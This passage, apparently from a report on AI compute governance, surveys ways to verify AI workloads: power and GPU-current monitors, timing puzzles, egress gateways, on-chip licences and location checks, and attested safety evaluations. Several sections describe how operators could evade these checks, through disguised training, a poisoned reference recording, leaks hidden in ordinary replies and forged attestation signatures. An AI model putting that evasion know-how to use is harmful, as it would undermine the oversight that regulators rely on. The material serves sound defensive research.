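In tests on 200 simulated recordings of each kind, the tracker detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs at every level of drift tested. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent with no drift but only 23 per cent with moderate drift. A modest meter is enough, but it must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33 per cent.

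The threat model assumes that the verifier owns a tamper-evident meter, while the operator controls everything behind it and knows exactly how the detector works. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of disguise at a total of 46 settings, and the tracker still caught at least 95 per cent of the recordings at 43 of them. The most effective disguise they found hid 73 per cent of five-minute recordings.

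A long training run gives the verifier many more chances to detect it. A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so acting on every alarm would mean about three false alarms a day at an honest facility. Kimpson and colleagues instead combined the evidence from successive recordings, with a target of one false alarm per 1,000 honest facilities over the whole period. After a day, this method caught 87 per cent of the runs that used the best disguise. With that disguise, a small model of 30 million parameters also needed 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a leading model.

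All the power recordings came from a computer simulation. Published measurements support the training part, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not compared it with a real service, and the false alarm rate depends heavily on it. Some legitimate work, such as processing a large batch of documents, may also make power use rise and fall regularly and trigger the alarm. Batteries that smooth a building's power demand could erase the signal, and operators may have good reasons to install them. The verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

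The hidden runs in the simulation were also large. The main run normally took nine-tenths of the power used for AI, and the smallest share tested was a fifth. A run the size of the 5 per cent gap would be much smaller, similar to the small training jobs that the test treats as normal background. The meter therefore looks promising for catching an operator that is using most of a building for secret training, but it can't rule out a hidden run small enough to fit in the gap.

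### Checking work against its declaration

The classifiers discussed so far try to recognise forbidden work, so the verifier has to anticipate what that work will look like. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) has the verifier recognise the declared work instead. The verifier records the GPU's current while the GPU does the work the operator has declared, then flags anything that looks different, so it needs no examples of forbidden work.

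Kimpson tested this on one H200, using 23.4 hours of recordings from 62 runs. The declared work was reading prompts, generating replies and sitting idle. The method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second recordings that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test with training hidden among declared work, it detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

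It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is a good result for one GPU, but at the same rate 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The true rate could be higher or lower, since the GPU served replies for only about half an hour of that time and was otherwise idle.

The monitor's reliability depends on its reference recording. If the recording omits part of the declared work, the failure is obvious. When Kimpson left out the idle periods, the monitor raised an alarm for almost all of the GPU's idle time. If the recording contains training, the monitor can miss later training while raising no alarms during honest work, so the lack of alarms gives false reassurance. A verifier therefore has to supervise the recording closely and test the monitor with known training from time to time. Even that may not be enough, because in one experiment a monitor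 spoiled in this way still flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training but missed a hidden run completely.

A commercial service would also be harder to describe than Kimpson's GPU, which ran a single model with 168 million parameters. A reference made from a few minutes of recording on one day wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. A provider that adds models and changes its software every week would constantly need new recordings, and each would carry a risk of error or cheating. Kimpson did not test an operator that adapts its disguise to the monitor.

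An alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared. The method reacted to harmless scientific calculations the same way it reacted to training, so an inspector would have to find out what had happened. Reacting to both is arguably right for checking a claim that no other workload ran, because any undeclared job makes the claim false.

### Testing whether a chip is busy

A verifier with no sensors in the building could set the GPUs work and time their answers. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026), the verifier trusts neither the GPU nor the computer that controls it, and sends puzzles that a GPU can solve much faster than other hardware. If another job is using the same circuits, the answers take longer.

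Monfared and colleagues tried three kinds of calculation that stress different parts of the chip, and a memory test. In the memory test, the verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data. At unpredictable moments, it requests a hash that the GPU can compute quickly only if the data are still there. When the data had moved to the host computer's memory, the answer took more than 350 milliseconds longer, a clear difference across 550 measurements. A 72-billion-parameter language model pushed some of the data out and caused a visible delay, but smaller models fit in memory alongside the data and caused no visible delay.

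The test therefore shows that most of the memory was free of other work, but it can't identify a job or rule out a small one. It also suits only chips that are supposed to be idle, since an operator serving a large model can't give up 60 gigabytes of each GPU's memory. The calculation puzzles leave more memory free but run continuously, so they use more power and slow down legitimate work.

Monfared and colleagues did not set an alarm threshold or report rates of false alarms or missed jobs. Their measurements show that the timings differ under controlled conditions, but a verifier would still have to find out how often ordinary delays look like cheating.

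### Controlling what leaves

If a verifier can't rule out a hidden job, it can try to keep the job's results inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues proposed a gateway for this purpose in June 2026, which hashes all traffic crossing the boundary.

With such a device, the operator worries that the verifier's equipment will copy its secrets, and the verifier worries that the operator's equipment will let hidden messages through. A single processor that both sides trusted would remove both worries, but Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no inspection technique good enough to rule out tampering by a highly capable manufacturer or state. Their design therefore lets each side check the other's equipment.

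Before traffic leaves, the gateway overwrites the parts of each message's header that could carry hidden information, and releases messages on a fixed schedule. Some replacement values have to be random. If either side chose them, it could encode information in them, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. A separate processor then hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier.

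Optical splitters, simple glass components that divide a beam of light, give each side a copy of what passes through. The operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that the verifier received nothing else. The verifier can confirm that the gateway used the agreed random numbers. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because each side can check what those processors send.

The gateway can support a claim that no large amount of unexplained data left through the monitored cables. Cankaya and colleagues expect very small leaks to remain possible, so a secret job whose useful result fits in a few bits would still be a risk. A stolen model or a large set of generated documents would be much harder to get out, although leakage through the wording of ordinary replies remains the largest unsolved problem.

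The design relies on guards and inspectors to rule out leaks by radio or along the power lines, on another facility to rerun the recorded jobs, and on a regulator to decide whether those jobs were allowed. The gateway doesn't limit hidden information coming into the building. Taps on the network between the chips could capture more of the computation, and the team plans to describe those taps separately.

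Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the gateway. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. They point out that other researchers have built similar traffic filters that run at full speed. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

### The building that nobody declared

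Even if all these sensors worked perfectly and the verifier could account for every operation in the building, the operator could still train a forbidden model somewhere else. Cankaya and colleagues place undeclared facilities outside the scope of their design, and the same limit applies to any meter, probe or puzzle, because each covers only the chips connected to it.

Evidence that no other workload ran has to come from outside the infrastructure. Ansari describes infrared imaging that can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, and registries that would track where advanced chips go. Heat shows that a building uses a lot of power, but not what it uses the power for. A registry helps only if it includes nearly every chip. An operator could also rent computing from several providers so that none of them sees the whole job.

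A hidden site could be small. At the speed in the earlier example, 500 chips could perform 5 × 10^23 operations in a month. They would draw about half a megawatt (roughly a kilowatt each), a twentieth of the declared cluster's demand, so a search for large data centres could easily miss them.

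## Limits that chips could measure or enforce

A limit built into a chip moves with the chip, unlike a meter on a building, so it might reach even an undeclared site with 500 chips. Researchers have proposed ways to count a chip's operations, check its location, cap how many chips work together, require a licence that expires, and stop a job. None of these requires understanding the model. But they work only on chips that include them, and most of today's chips don't.

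### Meters and licences

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides a licensing scheme into three parts. A meter tracks how much the chip does, a licence sets how much it may do, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when it reaches that limit.

Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a version that needs only new firmware. A regulator signs a licence that names one chip and grants it an allowance of clock cycles. The chip checks the signature, adds the allowance to its meter and counts down as it works. The method is called offline licensing because the chip can read a stored licence without a network connection. In a similar RAND proposal, a chip whose licence has expired falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. The idea is already in commercial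 use, as Intel sells licences that unlock features of its processors.

Counting a chip's clock cycles gives an upper limit on the operations it has performed. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations per second could perform at most 2.6 × 10^21 in a 30-day month, so a training run of 10^25 operations would use at least about 3,900 monthly licences. The count doesn't show whether the chips trained one new model or answered thousands of customers. Enforcing a limit on training runs therefore also requires evidence of which chips worked together and what they were computing.

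There are three main proposals for where to put the meter. The cheapest adapts counters that chips already have. An NVIDIA H100 can track its arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power use. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a dishonest operator, because firmware can access the counters and they were designed for debugging.

FlexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", puts the meter in a separate guarantee processor that shares a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can count operations, keep signed records and enforce a licence. If someone breaks the seal, the device erases its keys and can permanently disable the chip. A single enclosure is easier to harden than a whole chip surface, but one successful break defeats it. Nobody has published how much routing data through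 the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip. FlexHEG's designers are confident that some variant is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, the regulator signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature before adding to its allowance. While the allowance is zero, the block stops a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as some of its additions. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip.

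Petrie estimates that this would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. The 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors would use 400 million of the chip's 80 billion transistors, though their share of its area could differ. Ansari also thinks 40,000 transistors is a tight limit for a block that has to resist physical attacks. Even blocks three times as large would use only 1.5 per cent of the transistors, so space is unlikely to be the main problem. Testing is a bigger obstacle, since nobody had manufactured either this design or FlexHEG when Ansari wrote in April 2026.

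### Where a chip is

Location checks rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs it with its private key, and the server times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so

distance ≤ 300 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves little, because a congested network could explain it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume the worst whenever the measurements can't rule out a forbidden location. That would stop owners from using slow replies to evade the check, but it would also penalize honest owners with poor connections.

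Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen landmarks would be enough, at a total cost below $1 million over several years. Protecting the key is harder. The check locates whatever device holds the key, so an owner who extracted it could have another machine answer from the approved place. The TEE.fail attack makes this more than a theoretical risk. The check also needs an outside connection, which the SL5 draft forbids for the most sensitive facilities.

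Location verification is the limit closest to becoming law. Eight US lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would require chipmakers to add location verification to AI chips before exporting them. One of its sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, had earlier told Reuters of plans for rules that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The bill did not require this. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that avoided mandatory kill switches and put off throttling until after a feasibility study.

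In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called even the location requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says representatives of NVIDIA, a member of the association, privately agreed that the company could meet the requirement, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA did not confirm this. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already run on H100s.

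On 3 December 2026, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding the bill to the annual defence package, the last approval it needed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Five days later the House text included it, and Congress was on track to vote within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The strength of the evidence would depend on how regulators apply the law, because the draft would accept facility inspections, timed signals from the chip or statements by the company, which are the kind of assurance that verification is supposed to replace.

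NVIDIA's monitoring service, meanwhile, was originally optional but is now compulsory for some companies. *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA described the service as opt-in and said its GPUs contained no hardware tracking or kill switches. The service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in late November that neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the US must now use it to prove where their GPUs are.

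NVIDIA's technical description of Fleet Intelligence covers inventory, health checks and attestation, but not timed location checks. The service attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, and monitors older Hopper chips without attesting them. A neocloud's location report for a Hopper chip is therefore less trustworthy than one for a Blackwell chip.

Even a perfect location check would not show what the chip is doing. A GPU verified to be in Singapore could be training any model for a customer anywhere in the world.

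### How many chips can work together

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that exchange data quickly, so a limit on their connections could restrict training without affecting smaller jobs. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A "fixed set" lets chips communicate at full speed only within a group chosen in advance. An "adjustable cap" gives each chip a cryptographic identity and limits how many others it will exchange data with, and only a regulator can authorise a change. Fixed sets work poorly in data centres where hardware fails every day, since each replacement chip would need permission to join.

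Training methods are also weakening the link between connection speed and model size. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one such project, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

One proposal would limit traffic leaving a group of chips to 1 gigabyte per second. A full set of 16-bit updates for a 10-billion-parameter model is 20 gigabytes, so sending it would take 20 seconds, less than 1 per cent of a 38-minute interval. For a trillion-parameter model, it would take 33 minutes, most of the interval. The limit might hinder the largest models, although better compression would weaken it, but it would barely affect small ones.

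### How ready the limits are

Ansari's survey rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as production systems or working prototypes. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built.

| Limit | Available sooner | Harder version |
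|---|---|---|
| Total operations | None on the chip | Secure on-chip meter: requires R&D |
| Location | Signal delay, in software: near-term | Tamper-resistant hardware: requires R&D |
| Cluster size | Limits outside the chip: near-term | Limits inside the chip: speculative |
| Unexpired licence | Legal licence with reporting: currently deployable | Licence the chip enforces: requires R&D |
| Stopping a job | Cloud provider suspends the account: currently deployable | Off-switch in the chip: requires R&D |

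The easier versions depend on a cooperative company or a government with authority over it. Rivals negotiating a treaty can't assume either, and Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most needed for such a treaty are the least mature. Physical inspection is an exception because it is useful for treaties and available now.

Aarne and colleagues estimated that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. If work began in April 2026, the mechanisms would therefore be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. Such requirements are enforceable because advanced chipmaking is concentrated in a few companies, and Ansari expects that concentration to last until between 2032 and 2036.

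These ratings are one researcher's reading of the literature, and some of the evidence is already out of date. Ansari describes the lack of confidential computing across several GPUs as a central limitation of protected hardware, but by mid-2026 confidential computing was running across eight. That removes one obstacle, though the technology still isn't ready for a treaty because large training runs use thousands of chips.

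### From a limit to safety

Regulators care about operations because models trained with more of them have generally been more capable. A cap on operations restricts capability only while that relationship stays stable, and it is changing quickly. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^25 operations today would take

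10^25 ÷ 6² ≈ 3 × 10^23

in two years. That is less than the 5 × 10^23 operations that a 5 per cent accounting error could hide in the earlier example of a 10,000-chip cluster.

Hardware takes more than two years to reach the market. Even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, after five and a half years the same result would take about 2.4 × 10^22 operations, which 100 of the example's chips could perform in a week. A limit fixed at the factory would be useless by then. A regulator could lower an adjustable limit each year, but it would eventually fall to the amounts of computing that universities and small businesses use.

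Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, describes the same trend. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That puts them below the reporting threshold in a US executive order, since revoked, and Ansari cites researchers who want the EU to raise its own threshold to the same level.

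Developers can also gain capability without a large training run. They can fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used in the original training, or let a finished model use more computing on each answer. They can train a small model on the outputs of a large one. A limit inside the chips would cover the large model's training even if the developer never released that model, whereas a rule about released models might miss it. The chip limit would not help if the large model belonged to someone else.

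Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, prefers "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for better algorithms. It is a better guide to capability than the raw count, but a chip can measure only the raw count. Someone has to judge how well the developer used those operations.

Caps could still slow progress. O'Gara and colleagues report that the computing used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year. If efficiency also improved sixfold a year, effective compute would grow about 24-fold a year without a cap and sixfold under a fixed one. The difference may be smaller in practice, since Kaplan says public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a cap that also covered experiments, unlike one on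 individual training runs, might slow the discovery of better algorithms.

A meter could support the claim that a developer stayed below 10^25 operations. That claim may be useful in an agreement to slow development, but it is poor evidence that a model is harmless.

### Who controls the switch

A government that can withhold licences to stop dangerous training could also cut off a political opponent's company or another country's hospitals. O'Gara and colleagues warn of surveillance and overreach, and Ansari expects importing countries to object to a remote shut-off controlled by the few states that dominate chipmaking. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for an AI treaty, has no power to switch off a reactor remotely. Harsh controls may also encourage rivals to make their own chips without any limits.

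The usual reply is to divide the authority by requiring several governments to sign each licence. Because chips stop unless their licences are renewed, a unanimity rule would let any one of these governments shut them down by refusing to sign. A majority rule would avoid that but let most members cut off the rest. Ansari found no detailed design for sharing this power and rates multi-party control as speculative.

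Frequent renewals would also limit how much thought goes into each signature. In one case Petrie calculates, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each would need two licences per block each day, or two billion licences a day. Software would have to approve nearly all of them, so governments would in practice be agreeing on the software's rules and how to change them.

Supporters answer the sovereignty objection partly by pointing to trade. O'Gara and colleagues argue that if exporters could verify where chips are and what limits apply to them, they might sell to countries that would otherwise face a ban. Importers would have to weigh that access against the risk of a later shut-off.

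The signing keys would be a single point of failure. Anyone who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and losing every copy would eventually disable every chip. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places, using separate keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to approve each signature. A network failure could also stop the hospital's chatbot, so Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers for emergencies.

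The longer a chip's licence lasts, the longer a regulator may have to wait for the chip to stop. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) calls licensing a "pause button", but a chip with a week's allowance could keep working for a week after the regulator decided to stop it. If a model were causing harm, the operator could stop it much faster by shutting down the server.

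## Tying a safety test result to the model being served

The hospital would learn more about its chatbot from a test than from the number of operations used to train it. Suppose an auditor asks the model 500 questions that invite it to recommend a dangerous dose, and it answers 490 of them safely. The hospital still has to trust that the auditor ran the test and reported the score honestly, and that the provider then served the tested model. Researchers have built systems that reduce the need for both kinds of trust by running the test inside a TEE, which signs the score together with a hash of the model.

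### Attesting what a machine did

An ordinary attestation report identifies what a machine loaded. Property attestation adds a statement about something the machine did with it. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe such a statement in terms of an operation, its inputs and its outputs. The property is a stated relation between them. For a test, it is

score = Evaluate(model, tokenizer, test set)

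and the signed report contains a hash of each item in the formula. In the hospital's case, these would be the hash 5e2b of the audited weights from the earlier example, a hash of the tokenizer, a hash of the 500 questions and a hash of the score, 98 per cent.

The hospital also needs a trusted authority to supply reference values for these hashes. Only the auditor, or a regulator who has seen the questions, can confirm that the test's hash belongs to the dosing test and not to an easier one.

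The idea comes from the 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble that Imamura cites. In their version, an authority has to judge each configuration in advance and list those that have a property. The verifier then checks whether the prover's configuration is on the list. The newer systems measure the operation as it runs, so the evidence comes from the test itself.

Laminator was the first of them for machine learning. Its co-author N. Asokan describes it in the slides *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*. It could attest four things: how an attribute such as age is distributed in a dataset, that a model came from particular training data, that it got a certain score on a test, and that it gave a certain reply. The measurements added at most about 2 per cent to the running time of the first three. Zero-knowledge proofs can support similar claims without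 trusted hardware, but Asokan cites one system that needed about 15 minutes to prove a single step of training. Laminator ran on SGX, an older Intel TEE that protects single programs and can't use a GPU, so it suited small classifiers but not chatbots.

### A secret test on a secret model

A provider that saw the auditor's questions could train its model to pass the test, and an auditor that received the model's weights could leak them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that hides the questions from the provider and the weights from the auditor, then links the result to the model that users reach. (Imamura's *Attestable Audit* is a later, separate design.) The 2025 procedure has three stages, each run in a newly started TEE.

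The optional first stage prepares the model. Schnabl and colleagues included it because some TEEs are too small for a full model. The TEE starts from a public software image, creates a key pair and attests to both. After checking the attestation, the provider encrypts its weights so that only this TEE can read them. The TEE quantises the weights, hashes the original and the quantised copy, and returns the quantised copy to the provider in encrypted form. It also publishes a signed statement that the two hashes belong to a model and its quantised version.

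In the second stage, the provider uploads the encrypted model and the auditor uploads the encrypted test, which consists of questions and the code that marks the answers. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, an enclosure that stops either side's code from interfering with the measurements. Only one combined score comes out, and a single number has room for very little of the questions or the weights. The TEE signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to that score, and publishes it in a transparency log. (The pseudocode for this step signs the two hashes but leaves out the score. Anyone building the system should follow the main text instead, since an unsigned score could be replaced.)

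The third stage serves users. A new TEE downloads the statements from the log and includes them in its own attestation report, so the hospital can see the score before it sends anything. The provider loads its model, and the TEE shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match the one in the statements. The hospital then encrypts its question to the TEE. It receives the reply along with a signed record of the model's hash, the question, the reply and the score.

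| Stage | What the provider learns | What the auditor learns | What the hospital learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The quantised weights | Hashes of both versions | Hashes of both versions |
| Test | The score, but not the questions | The score, but not the weights | The score and the hashes of model and test |
| Serve | Nothing about the question or reply | Nothing about the question or reply | The reply, linked to the score |

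The company hosting the machines only ever sees encrypted data. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test questions beforehand. The hospital never sees the test, so it depends on them to choose good questions.

The design leaves a gap between the second and third stages because it lets a provider test the quantised model and serve the full one, on the grounds that the quantised model is a fair approximation. The signed statement from the first stage proves that the quantised model was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. A cautious hospital could insist that the provider serve the exact version it tested.

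### What the prototype scored and cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEEs, which had no access to a GPU. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, quantised to 4 bits, on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. MMLU tests general knowledge, XSum tests summarisation of news articles, and ToxicChat contains messages that may provoke toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the same quantised model on ordinary CPUs and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

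| | TEE, 4 cores | Ordinary CPU, 4 cores | Ordinary CPU, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

At 1.84 tokens per second, generating 500 summaries of 38 tokens (the median length) would take nearly three hours, compared with about a minute and a half on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report that inference cost 21.7 times as much as on the GPU, but that figure is for the ordinary four-core CPU. Inference in the TEE cost about 48 times as much as on the GPU.

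Most of that difference came from using a CPU rather than a GPU. With the same number of cores, the TEE was only 10 per cent slower than the ordinary machine. The TEE cost about twice as much because Amazon's system required renting a larger machine and leaving half its cores to the host. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times, and the later measurements on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips suggest it could be much lower still.

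The scores show how much an audit of a quantised copy might miss. The 16-bit model scored 7.5 percentage points higher on MMLU, although part of the difference came from replies the marking code couldn't read. Without those replies, the quantised model in the TEE scored 57.4 per cent. In a separate comparison of readable answers, the 4-bit version scored 56.2 per cent and the 8-bit version 57.5 per cent, so going from 8 bits to 4 made little difference to knowledge.

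Toxicity changed even less. The 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit versions gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic replies out of 500. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that quantisation may have a minimal effect on toxicity, but there were too few toxic replies to establish that. With 12 in 500, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.4 to 4.1 per cent. The automatic classifier that judged the replies will also have made some mistakes. A provider that wanted to rely on a quantised copy's safety score would need a much larger test to show that the full model is no worse.

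### Following a model through fine-tuning and into a conversation

A provider may fine-tune a model after its audit, quantise it for cheaper serving and then use it in long conversations. PAL\*M, the successor to Laminator, covers each of these steps for large language models. It runs in a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX, with an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode.

When the provider fine-tunes a model, the report contains hashes of the original model, the tokenizer, the training settings, the training data and the resulting model. For quantisation, it contains the same items except the training data. A verifier can join reports whose hashes match. If the fine-tuned model, the model tested on dosing and the model that answered the doctor all have the hash 5e2b, then all three reports concern the same weights. Fine-tuning the model after the test would change its hash, so the test report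 would no longer match the report on the answer.

A chat reply depends on the earlier conversation as well as the latest question, so PAL\*M can attest a whole session, with hashes of the model, the tokenizer, the latest question, the reply and the conversation so far. If a dangerous recommendation followed an hour of misleading questions, the hospital's records would show that too.

Large training datasets often don't fit in protected memory, so the software fetches records from an ordinary disk as it needs them, usually in random order. PAL\*M hashes the records as the software reads them, because a hash taken at the start would miss any changes the operator made to the disk afterwards. An ordinary hash would vary with the reading order, so PAL\*M uses a multiset hash, which gives the same result in any order. It turns each record into a number, multiplies the numbers together and keeps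 the remainder after dividing by a large prime.

For example, suppose three records become the numbers 3, 5 and 7, and the prime is 11. Their product in any order is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11. If the operator replaces the second record with one that becomes 8, the product is 168 and the remainder is 3. The real prime is 2,048 bits long, which makes it impractical to find a substitute record that gives the same remainder.

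An operator who controls the order in which a model sees its training data can influence how the model turns out, so PAL\*M hashes each record together with its position in the dataset. If the software requests record 12 and the disk returns record 40, the final value will be wrong. This method works only for operations that read every record exactly once. Other operations need a Merkle tree, which takes more work per record.

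The training data's usual published hash won't match the multiset hash, so PAL\*M can also attest that both hashes came from the same data. This attestation took about five and a half minutes for a hundredth of BookCorpus, a large collection of books, and is needed only once for each dataset.

### What the extra measurements cost

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested PAL\*M on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They report an overhead of under 11 per cent for common operations, but two of their results for such operations are 11.2 and 11.4 per cent. They divide the extra time by the running time with PAL\*M. Dividing by the running time without it, as is more usual, gives larger figures. The table uses the more usual method and gives figures for Llama-3.1-8B in every row except the last, which involves no model. Operations that used a dataset read it from disk.

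| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 258 minutes | 262 minutes | 1.4% |
| Quantising | 12.9 minutes | 13.5 minutes | 5% |
| Testing on MMLU | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes | 13% |
| Chat session of 50 prompts | 227 seconds | 256 seconds | 13% |
| Replies attested singly | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 198% |
| Preparing part of BookCorpus for training | 236 seconds | 379 seconds | 60% |

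Both columns come from a machine already running in confidential mode, so the figures exclude the overhead of confidential computing itself. The figures vary so much because the measurements take a nearly fixed time. Adding a record to the multiset hash takes about 2.4 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 311 milliseconds that fine-tuning spends on that record but large compared with the 4 milliseconds that preparing the data takes. Loading the MMLU questions into protected memory and hashing them once cut the extra time for that test to under 3 per cent.

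Hashing the 15-gigabyte Llama model took about 27 seconds, whether for a single reply or a session of 50 prompts. Doctors using a hospital chatbot couldn't wait that long for every reply, but the system could hash the weights once at start-up and refer to the result in later reports, as other systems do. A safety test needs only one report, so even a 13 per cent overhead should be acceptable.

### What the protocol's proof covers

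Chantasantitam and colleagues checked PAL\*M's protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for any sequence of messages an attacker could use to break a security claim. They modelled data in memory or on disk, each with public or secret outputs. In all four cases, Tamarin confirmed that an attacker who controls the network and the host's software can't learn the signing keys or get a verifier to accept a false report. For data on disk, they proved one step by hand.

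This is good evidence that the protocol's logic is sound. Tamarin examines a simplified model in which hashes and signatures are unbreakable, so it can't find bugs in the Python program that does the measuring. This simplified model also treats the CPU and GPU as a single trusted unit and leaves out the possibility that the operator reassigns the GPU.

Physical attacks on the hardware, side channels (which reveal secrets through signs such as timing) and denial of service are out of scope. Excluding physical attacks matters most if the provider owns the machines, because it could extract an attestation key, as in TEE.fail, and sign a perfect score for a test that never took place. An operator could also use denial of service to block the release of a poor score.

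Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several vendors, so that verifiers can choose which to trust and depend less on any one vendor. But every TEE then holds the weights and the questions, so breaking one is enough to expose them.

### Trials with government institutes

In 2024, the UK's AISI (then called the AI Safety Institute), Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined tested an evaluation of this kind on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud. In place of secret material, they used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The rest was spent writing the evaluation code and getting both sides to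 approve it.

The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out, but not that either would trust the system with real secrets. Evidence of that came in August 2026, when Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, from Google's lighter range. The Singapore AI Safety Institute tested it with private prompts designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. AVERI, a non-profit that studies AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.

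Models often train on test questions, even by accident, which was part of the motivation for *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. A TEE would still attest a score inflated in this way, so what the score means depends partly on whether the questions were kept secret.

Their method addresses a problem that the three-stage design largely avoids by using a sandbox. Google wanted to hide parts of the code that runs the model, but an evaluator can't tell whether hidden code might copy its questions. The proposal lets each side black out parts of its program if the TEE can confirm that those parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out. Both sides review the rest, and nothing runs until both approve.

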